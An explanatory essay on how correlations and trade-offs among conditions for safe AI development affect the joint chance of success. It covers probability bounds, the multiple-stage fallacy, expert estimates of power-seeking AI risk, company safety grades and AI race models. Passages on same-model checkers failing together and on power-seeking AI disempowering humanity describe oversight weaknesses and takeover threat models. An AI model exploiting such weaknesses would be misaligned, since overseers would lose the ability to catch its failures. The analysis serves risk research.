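# Negative correlations and trade-offs among the conditions for safe AI development

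## What correlation does to the chance that everything goes right

Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI begin with a list of things that must go right. Engineers must align AI systems, which means making them pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Companies must deploy the systems carefully, which includes testing them, holding them back if the tests go badly, and monitoring them in use. Governments must be competent enough to keep control of the technology and stop developers who skip those steps. Each item is a condition for safe development, and on many accounts a single failure is enough to cause disaster.

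The overall chance of success depends on how likely each condition is and on whether the conditions tend to hold in the same futures. If researchers solve alignment, careful deployment might be more likely, because a society able to solve alignment is probably capable in other ways too. But it might also be less likely, because a company that trusts its systems sees less reason for caution. Two conditions are *positively correlated* when success in one makes the other more likely, and *negatively correlated* when it makes the other less likely.

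People who expect positive correlation usually point to a common factor, such as a society's competence, that raises or lowers the chance of every condition at once. Those who expect negative correlation point to particular mechanisms. Safety work that takes time may intensify a race between developers. Safer systems may tempt people into riskier uses, and a slowdown in one country may let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Years without a disaster may make people complacent. Publishing models openly may guard against concentrated power but make central control harder. Estimating the size of these effects requires evidence, but some arithmetic comes first because it limits how much any of them could matter.

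### Two conditions

Let A stand for "alignment works" and B for "deployment is careful", and let P(A) be the chance of A. If the two are independent, so that learning about one tells an observer nothing about the other, the chance of both is the product of the separate chances. In general there is a correction:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance. If each condition scores 1 in futures where it holds and 0 where it fails, the covariance is the average of the product of the scores minus the product of their averages. The formula is nearly a definition, but it is useful because it isolates what multiplying the probabilities leaves out. Covariance is positive when the conditions tend to hold together, negative when one tends to hold where the other fails, and zero when they are independent.

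Suppose alignment and careful deployment each have an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 64%. If the failures never coincide, alignment fails in one fifth of futures and deployment in a different fifth. Both conditions hold in the remaining 60%, so the covariance is −4 percentage points. Deployment is then certain to be careful if alignment fails, but has only a 75% chance of being careful if alignment works. Even this large a difference lowers the chance of both by only four points. At the other extreme, the failures always coincide, and both conditions hold in 80% of futures.

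No arrangement can fall outside that range of 60% to 80%. In general, the chance that all the conditions hold is never higher than the chance of the least likely one. For n conditions, it is never lower than the sum of their separate chances minus (n − 1), or zero if that figure is negative. These limits go back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies them to chains of AI agents in which every agent must succeed.

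People more often quote a correlation coefficient than a covariance. The coefficient is the covariance rescaled so that it lies between −1 and 1, but two yes-or-no events cannot always reach the ends of that scale. A finance paper, *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), derives the lowest value available for events with chances p and q:

lowest correlation = [max(0, p + q − 1) − pq] / √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

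If two conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, the correlation between them can be as low as −1. At 80% each the lowest possible correlation is −0.25, and at 90% each it is about −0.11. Two likely events have to overlap most of the time, which limits how negative their correlation can be. At 80% each, a correlation of −0.2 is therefore most of the way to the worst case, though it may sound mild.

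### Three conditions, and longer lists

Add competent government as a third condition, C, also with an 80% chance. The overall chance then depends on how the failures fall:

| How the failures fall | Chance that all three conditions hold |
|---|---|
| All three conditions succeed or fail together | 80% |
| The conditions are independent | 51.2% |
| No two conditions ever fail in the same future | 40% |

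The middle figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The lowest assumes that the three failures never overlap, so each covers a separate 20% of futures and together they cover 60%, leaving 40%. Multiplying could therefore give an answer as much as about 29 points too low or 11 points too high.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also break down the gap between the product and the true figure. With three conditions, the gap is the covariance between A and the joint event "B and C", plus P(A) times the covariance between B and C. In the worst case above, these terms are −8 and −3.2 percentage points, which together account for the drop from 51.2% to 40%.

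Knowing how each pair of conditions behaves is not enough to determine the chance that all of them hold. If the three conditions at 80% show zero correlation in every pair, that chance can be anywhere from 48% to 52%, depending on how often all three fail at once. The range widens when the pairs are strongly linked. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two cases with three components at 60% each and the same behaviour in every pair, yet all three components succeed 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other. An estimate built from pairwise judgements ("alignment and regulation seem a bit opposed") is therefore uncertain even if every judgement is right.

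Three or more conditions cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If A and C both tend to fail when B holds, then they tend to fail together, which pushes their correlation upward. For n equally correlated conditions, the lowest possible correlation is −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two conditions, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and about −0.11 for ten. Kadane (2014) gives a short proof in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables*. If every variable is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation ρ, then the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. A variance cannot be negative, so ρ must be at least −1/(n − 1).

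Even within this limit, negative correlations can greatly reduce the chance that every condition holds, because weak correlations between many pairs add up. Suppose five conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, and exactly one fails in every future. The correlation between any two is only −0.25, but the chance that all five hold is zero, compared with 33% if they were independent. If there are ten conditions at 80% each and exactly two fail in every future, a correlation of −0.11 is enough to lower the chance from 11% to zero.

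These cases are contrived, which offers some comfort. They require the same number of failures in every possible future, and none of the mechanisms people have proposed for AI is that precise. For a long list of fairly likely conditions, a common factor could also, in principle, raise the estimate by many more points than trade-offs could lower it. If ten conditions each have an 80% chance of holding and they succeed or fail together, all ten hold in 80% of futures, compared with the 11% that multiplication gives.

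### When one success is enough

Everything so far assumes that safety requires every condition. If one success is enough, the effect of correlation reverses. Two conditions with a 50% chance each show this most plainly:

| Correlation between the two | Chance of success if both are necessary | Chance of success if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly negative | 0% | 100% |
| None | 25% | 75% |
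| Perfectly positive | 50% | 50% |

If two conditions, A and B, are perfectly negatively correlated, exactly one of them holds in every future. A plan that requires both therefore always fails, while a plan that requires only one of them, no matter which, always succeeds. More generally, the chance that at least one condition holds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so with P(A) and P(B) fixed, any fall in the chance of both raises the chance of at least one by the same amount.

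Writers on risk have names for these structures, but the names describe how a disaster happens, not how it is avoided. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a conjunctive model as one in which a disaster occurs only when several conditions coincide, and a disjunctive model as one in which any one of several conditions can cause it. If safety requires all of alignment, careful deployment and competent government, the risk is disjunctive, since any one failure is enough to cause disaster. If any one of several safeguards could prevent the disaster by itself, the risk is conjunctive.

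Some authors treat AI safety in that second way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, model it as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same idea to alignment techniques. They borrow the engineering principle of defence in depth, which is to stack several protections so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

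Positive correlation between failures therefore weakens layered safeguards, and in real AI systems it can be strong. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 test missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. A company that uses a second copy of a model to check the first gets much less protection than the product of the two failure rates would suggest. In a pipeline where both agents must succeed, the same overlap would help, because the failures would fall on fewer missions.

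Many arrangements need more than one thing to go right but not everything, and whether correlation helps or hurts them can also depend on the separate chances. Suppose a decision requires at least two of three checkers to be right. If each checker is right 61% of the time, correlation hurts, because a majority is right 66% of the time when the checkers are independent and only 61% when they are perfectly correlated. If each is right 30% of the time, perfect correlation helps, raising the chance of a correct majority from 22% to 30%.

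AI safety probably mixes the structures. Alignment may be indispensable while several techniques could each deliver it, so one item on the list contains a set of layers. Those layers can in turn depend on another item. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven ways of failing, one of which is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the alignment tax. This tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. The low-tax techniques in their comparison share nearly all the other failure modes, and the two techniques that avoid most of those have a high tax. A stack of high-tax techniques may therefore look technically diverse and still fail all at once if no company will accept the tax. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests, but it shows why the failure rates of individual techniques are a poor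 guide to the strength of the stack.

### Three claims that go by the name of "trade-off"

"There is a trade-off between alignment and competent government" could mean that the two vary inversely across possible futures, that work on one harms the other, or that some pressure lowers both. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences. (There is a further usage. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, has conditions that "trade off" in the sense that enough success in one makes another unnecessary, which is a point about structure and not about correlation.)

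A negative correlation between two conditions affects how likely they are to hold together, but it doesn't imply that either one undermines the other. Suppose AI progress turns out either slow or fast, with equal chances. In the slow case, researchers have time to work on alignment and solve it 90% of the time, but governments feel no urgency and rise to the task only 50% of the time. In the fast case, these figures are swapped. Each condition has a 70% chance overall, and multiplying gives 49%, but the true chance of both is 45%, so a forecast should take the correlation into account. The correlation comes entirely from the pace of progress, however, so a donor who funds alignment research in this world does not make governments any less likely to rise to the task.

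The claim that work on one condition harms the other is causal, and it can be true even where the two are positively correlated. In Kadane's farming example, each pot holds six seeds from one parent. Shared genes make the seedlings in a pot do well or badly together, but they also compete for light and nutrients, so a seedling that does well harms its neighbours. Both forces can operate at once, and the data reflect only their net effect. In a soybean experiment with 20 pots, Kadane estimated a positive association and concluded that competition was not the dominant force, though it may still have been present.

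The same can happen with AI, as some invented numbers show. Let half of all possible futures contain a competent society and half an incompetent one:

| | Chance that alignment works | Chance of careful deployment if alignment works | Chance of careful deployment if alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent society | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Incompetent society | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| All futures together | 60% | 65% | 37.5% |

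In either kind of society, success at alignment lowers the chance of careful deployment by ten percentage points. Across all futures, however, the two are positively correlated, because most successes at alignment occur in the competent society, where deployment is usually careful regardless. An observer who found that careful developers also tend to have well-aligned systems would learn something about the common factor but very little about whether alignment work makes developers careless.

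Work that improves one necessary condition can still be worthwhile if it harms another. Whether it helps overall depends on the proportional gain in one and the proportional loss in the other. Suppose alignment and careful deployment are independent and each has a 60% chance, for a joint chance of 36%. A project that raises alignment to 70% but lowers careful deployment to 55% raises the joint chance to 38.5%. If it lowers careful deployment to 50% instead, the joint chance falls to 35%.

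A pressure that makes both conditions less likely creates a *positive* correlation between them. People misclassify this case most often, because such a pressure can look like a trade-off between speed and safety. Racing, which means developing faster or less carefully than one otherwise would in order to arrive before a rival, plausibly leaves less time for alignment research and less patience for careful deployment. Suppose the race is mild in half of all futures, where each condition has a 90% chance, and fierce in the other half, where each has a 50% chance. Each condition then has a 70% chance overall, as in the example of slow and fast progress, but the chance of both is 53% rather than 45%. Multiplying 70% by 70% gives 49%, which is four points too pessimistic.

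Racing pressure still lowers the chance that both conditions hold. If the race were mild in every future, that chance would be 81%. If it were fierce in every future, the chance would be 25% and the correlation would vanish, because correlation depends on how much the pressure varies between futures, not on how much harm it does in each. Evidence that racing damages several conditions at once is therefore a reason to lower the estimate for each of them, but not to think that they work against each other.

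When safety rests on several layers, a shared cause weakens each layer and makes them fail together. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure, and that the institutions meant to prevent a catastrophe may be the ones a recovery would depend on. Engineers have long had to allow for shared causes of failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety practice at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, splits the joint failure of two barriers into a common cause that defeats both and the remaining chance that each fails on its own. If each barrier fails independently once in a hundred demands, both fail once in ten thousand. Adding a common cause that strikes once in a thousand demands makes joint failure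 eleven times as likely, and almost all of it is then due to the common cause. Making either barrier more reliable would then barely help, though building the two on different technologies or separate power supplies might.

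## The case that the conditions succeed or fail together

The case for competence as a common factor is that solving alignment, deploying carefully and governing well draw on some of the same abilities, such as telling a real solution from a fake one and acting on bad news when ignoring it would be profitable. If those abilities determine most outcomes, multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities underestimates the chance that all of them are met, and any trade-offs between the conditions are small compared with the effect of the shared abilities.

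### Soares's list

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepts much of this but is still one of the field's best-known pessimists. In a 2022 post, he put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) above 90% within our lifetimes, and defended the figure with a long list of things that must go right.

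Some of the conditions concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI system to keep the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation must know of that plan and accept it. The organisation then needs time to build, align and deploy the system. Soares thinks this very likely requires either one organisation to be years ahead of everyone else, or every organisation capable of building AGI to be cautious and avoid pressuring the others. Governments must also avoid blunders that would block the plan.

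Other items concern the technical work and the team that does it. Alignment researchers have to be central to the development effort and see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must do much of this before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one while they finish. Managers have to recognise fake alignment solutions under severe time pressure, and staff have to notice warning signs. The team must also avoid leaking the technology or splitting up in a way that spreads it. Soares uses a common-factor argument to leave deliberate misuse off the list, reasoning that people who had met all these conditions would probably be reasonable about the rest.

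He expects readers to object that the items are correlated, and he agrees. Being able to solve one of these problems is evidence of being able to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He adds that however long the list gets, his estimate of the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

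Soares sets the floor at the chance that humanity is competent, which assumes that a competent humanity would almost certainly get through the whole list. Without that assumption, the floor is the chance that humanity is competent multiplied by the chance that a competent humanity gets through the list. If a competent humanity had a 99% chance at each of ten independent items, it would clear all ten about 90% of the time, and Soares's floor would roughly hold. At 80% each, it would clear all ten only 11% of the time, and adding items would lower the estimate further.

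Soares is pessimistic because he thinks the common factor is low. His main evidence is the US government's response to COVID, which he says included banning private tests and warning citizens against protective equipment. He argues that the pandemic was the kind of shock that some people hope an early AI accident would give governments, and that it did not produce a competent response. He thinks his whole argument could fail only if humanity became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

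Some items on the list also "trade off against each other," by which Soares means that success at one can make another unnecessary. This makes survival somewhat more likely than it would be if every item were necessary.

### How much room a common factor leaves for trade-offs

Suppose half of all possible worlds are competent, and that alignment and careful deployment each have an 80% chance in those worlds and a 20% chance in the rest. Suppose also that the two are independent within each kind of world. Both conditions then hold in 64% of competent worlds and 4% of incompetent ones, or 34% overall. Each condition has a 50% chance overall, so a forecaster who multiplied the two chances would get 25%.

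If the two conditions work against each other as strongly as mathematically possible within each kind of world, while each keeps its own chance of holding, the joint chance falls from 64% to 60% in competent worlds and from 4% to zero in incompetent ones. The average is then 30%. Someone who believes in a strong common factor can therefore accept the most extreme trade-offs of this kind and still maintain that multiplying the conditions' overall chances is too pessimistic.

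The result is very different when the common factor is weak. If each of two conditions has a 60% chance of holding in competent worlds and a 40% chance in others, the chance that both hold is 26% without trade-offs, barely above the 25% you get by multiplying their overall chances. With the strongest possible trade-offs, it drops to 10%.

| Chance of each condition in competent and incompetent worlds | Chance of both, no trade-offs | Chance of both, strongest trade-offs |
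|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (no common factor) | 25% | 0% |
| 60% and 40% | 26% | 10% |
| 75% and 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 80% and 20% | 34% | 30% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |

If competence raises or lowers the chance of each of two conditions from 50% by an amount d, the chance that both hold is ¼ + d² without trade-offs and d with the strongest ones. Trade-offs can therefore lower the joint chance by at most (½ − d)². This limit shrinks as d approaches ½, because a strong common factor determines most outcomes by itself and trade-offs can change few of them. When d is ¼, each condition has a 75% chance if competence is high and a 25% chance if it is low. The strongest trade-offs then exactly cancel the benefit of the common factor, and multiplying the two overall chances of 50% happens to give the correct joint chance of 25%.

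The strength of the common factor therefore determines how much trade-offs of this kind can matter. But this limit applies only to negative links that leave each condition's own chance unchanged. If success at alignment made companies more careless, and this lowered the chance of careful deployment in competent worlds from 80% to 60%, the joint chance would fall from 34% to 26% even if the two conditions were otherwise independent. That drop is twice as large as the strongest rearrangement of failures could cause.

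The same model can express Soares's position. If the 80% and 20% stay the same but only one world in twenty is competent, each condition has a 23% chance of being met. Multiplying the two chances gives about 5%, while the true joint chance is 7%. The correlation raises the chance of success by about a third, but it is still terrible, and nearly half of it comes from the few competent worlds. So a person can be right that the conditions succeed or fail together and still have no grounds for optimism.

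### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who expect positive correlation often accuse their opponents of the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined about a decade ago. The web entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example, a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

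On this account, Silver's mistake was to judge the late stages without considering what he would have learned from four successes. In the two-worlds model, suppose there is an even chance that Trump passes each stage 80% of the time or passes each 20% of the time. After four successes, the probability of the first possibility is more than 99%, and the chance of passing the fifth stage has risen from 50% to about 80%.

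The entry describes two other reasons such estimates come out too low, neither of which has much to do with correlation. Forecasters overlook alternative routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

To correct Silver's error, a forecaster multiplies conditional probabilities (the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, and so on). This formula is exact however the events are related. Forgetting to condition makes an estimate too low when one success makes the next more likely, and too high when it makes the next less likely, as would happen if successful alignment made careful deployment less likely. The fallacy is therefore not evidence that the conditions for safe AI are positively correlated.

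Both sides of the debate about AI risk can also make the charge, because one side lists what must go wrong for disaster and the other lists what must go right for survival. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to three premises for catastrophe, which multiply to 77%. He then said this was probably too low because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy. Optimists can make the same complaint about his list of requirements for survival.

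A more recent exchange is about whether it is enough to say that one's estimates are conditional. In a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog split the case for extinction from misaligned AI into five stages and multiplied their probabilities to get 2.6%. The blogger denied committing the fallacy, because each probability assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed, and added that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that it is easy to state a condition but hard to revise one's picture of the world to fit it. He objected especially to taking a detached "outside view" of each stage. Someone who took that view of the risk from superintelligence in each year, and found 1% reasonable every time, would get a 63% chance of extinction within a century.

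That last calculation is an example of the fallacy described in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. The post explains that small errors in the probabilities of many sub-events add up to a large error in the total, and that a list of many separate routes to an outcome can exaggerate its chance, just as a list of many requirements can understate it. Participants in a discussion reported in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought that a list of premises for doom leans towards optimism. They advised against simply replacing it with a list of requirements for survival, which leans towards pessimism, and wanted the two kinds of model balanced against each other.

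### What the Carlsmith reviewers' numbers show

One body of estimates lets an observer check whether people's judgements about different stages move together. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises, each assuming the ones before it. About a dozen reviewers, among them Soares, supplied their own numbers. A panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, later did the same, and Carlsmith (2023) compared their answers with his in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

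| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned but attractive version | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This ends in the disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
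| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The six premises form 15 pairs. For 13 of them, the reviewers' answers are positively correlated, so a reviewer who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for the others. The correlations use log-odds instead of probabilities so that differences near 0% and 100% count properly. The 15 correlations are far from independent because they all come from the same ten or so people. The chance of getting 13 or more positive signs from 15 coin flips, about 0.4%, therefore means very little here.

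People's estimates for two events can also be correlated when the events themselves are independent. Suppose optimists give each of two coins a 60% chance of landing heads, and pessimists give each a 40% chance. Their answers are perfectly correlated, even though the coins are independent. The reviewers' answers could likewise move together because of each reviewer's general outlook. For example, someone who believes that commercial incentives generally defeat good intentions will rate the incentives to build dangerous AI highly and also expect companies to deploy it badly. Every reviewer was also asked for conditional probabilities, so their estimates should already account for any link they saw between the events.

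The pattern does matter to someone who has no idea which reviewer is right, and for whom each reviewer describes a possible world, like the competent and incompetent worlds above. Nine reviewers gave a plain number for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers first and then averaging the results gives 11.2%, twice as much. Leaving out the most sceptical reviewer, who put two of the premises at 0.5% or less, narrows the gap to 7.8% against 12.6%. A survey of 42 people concerned with AI risk shows a similar effect on nearly the same premises. The average risk is about 17% when each respondent's answers are kept together and about 10% when they are shuffled between respondents.

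When experts disagree about how hard the whole problem is, pooling their views should make the conditions look positively correlated. This is a good reason not to multiply the experts' average probabilities for each condition, but it doesn't show whether success at alignment would make a real company more or less careful.

Some of the individual answers point towards a negative link. The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did, but they thought enormous damage from deployed systems was much less likely. One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, put the difficulty premise at 80% and the damage premise at 10%, expecting warning signs and feedback to prevent the worst failures. General optimism or pessimism cannot explain that combination. It fits a belief that people are more careful when they can see that alignment is hard,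 which is the hopeful side of a trade-off between alignment and caution.

The superforecasters' totals depend heavily on the method. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six together was 1%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Gaps like these could come from correlated views, poor conditioning or routes to disaster that the six premises leave out, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

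### Whether companies that are good at one safety measure are good at others

Data on companies would at least concern conduct rather than opinion. If competence is a strong common factor, a developer that tests its models thoroughly should also tend to have sound governance and a serious plan for extreme risks. The latest broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. An independent panel graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

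| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
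| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Converted to grade points, the letter grades are positively correlated across all 15 pairs of domains, with coefficients from 0.60 (risk assessment and current harms) to 0.97 (existential safety and information sharing). At face value, this is the pattern a strong common factor would produce, and nothing in the table suggests that companies do better in one domain by doing worse in another.

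However, these correlations come from only nine companies. Even if the nine were a random sample, a coefficient of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. Much of the positive pattern also comes from the gap between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other six. Among those six, current harms has a correlation of only about 0.1 with safety frameworks and about −0.3 with risk assessment. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for instance, got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. Six companies are too few to establish a negative link.

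The weak spot matters because current harms is the domain that measures results most directly, through safety benchmark scores, the robustness of safeguards and the record of real incidents. The other domains depend more on policies, procedures and disclosures, so a company that publishes a lot can earn credit in nearly all of them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, including the four with the highest overall grades. The panel also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

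The domains also share graders. Seven experts graded the companies, and although not all of them graded every domain, each could weigh the evidence within a domain as they saw fit. An expert who thinks well of a company may give it higher grades in every domain they assess. Using a separate panel for each domain and hiding company names would reduce this effect, though famous companies would be hard to disguise.

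The choice of companies could also bias the correlations, in either direction. The institute chose them largely by their models' position on a public leaderboard and their continued investment, with some allowance for region, so the table covers firms that reached the frontier or came close. If safety work slows a company down, firms that invested heavily in every measure may be missing from the table, and the correlations among the rest would understate how often good practices go together. But if companies reach the frontier either by being very skilled or by cutting corners, the table will contrast skilled, careful firms with hasty ones, and good practices will seem to go together more than they do across the industry.

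Scores can also be highly correlated and still be low. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers alignment research and plans for controlling very capable systems. The companies that did best in the other domains also did best in this one, but the panel still considered their efforts inadequate. This is close to the situation Soares describes, in which the conditions rise and fall together and all of them are too low.

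Finally, comparing companies at one moment can miss changes that affect all of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published fuller safety frameworks while weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. When the leading companies all improve their frameworks and loosen their pledges together, their ranking barely changes, and the correlations between domains can stay just as high.

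## The case that costly safety measures intensify racing

A company that makes its safety pledges depend on what its competitors do presumably expects a cost from being the only one to keep such pledges. That cost is called the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned AI system instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

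Suppose two developers are equally able, and one spends six months on safety work that the other skips. The careful developer will finish an equally capable system six months later. If finishing first brings most of the profit or power, the careful developer can either keep its precautions and let a less careful rival lead, or cut them to keep up. Either way, the leading system is less safe than it would have been without the race. If the careful developer cuts its precautions, its rival has more reason to drop any it still takes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rests on the same premise, that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.

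### A race in which safety lowers your score

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model that most later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

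score = c − s

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ determines how large the alignment tax is relative to differences in skill. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is large, differences in skill decide most races and the points lost to precautions matter comparatively little, but if µ is small, precautions can lower a team's score by more than any advantage in skill could make up.

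The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

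s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) whenever teams take any risk. Halving µ, which in effect doubles the tax, halves the level of safety. Doubling the number of teams or the enmity between them also halves it.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', its safety is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

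| Teams | Enmity e | Capability range µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A lower tax and less enmity always reduce the chance of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and the tax is low. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

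Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. This result may not be robust. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk, except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Enmity is easier to influence than the tax. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule to the model that the winner gives part of its prize to good causes. If teams value those causes as much as their own victory, giving away half the prize halves the effective enmity. For two bitter rivals with public capabilities and µ = 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

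The Armstrong model leaves out the possibility of a careful team losing to a careless one. All its teams have the same preferences, and the most capable always wins, so the danger comes entirely from teams cutting their own precautions. Jensen and colleagues let developers differ in how difficult they think safety is. In their model, subsidising the computing costs of a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rival typically makes the race safer, but the same subsidy often makes the race more dangerous if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

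### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In the Armstrong model, a team never expects to lose by entering the race, because disaster is worth zero and every other outcome is worth at least that much. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens when disaster is bad enough that pursuing AGI has a negative expected value. Each firm in their model divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays arrival.

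When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms in the race, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

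A firm can have reason to enter the race even if it would prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 300 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 40%. A firm certain to win expects 60 − 120 = −60, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −120, while one that enters with an even chance of winning expects 30 − 120 = −90. Entering remains better even if the added competition raises the chance of doom, as long as that chance stays below about 49%.

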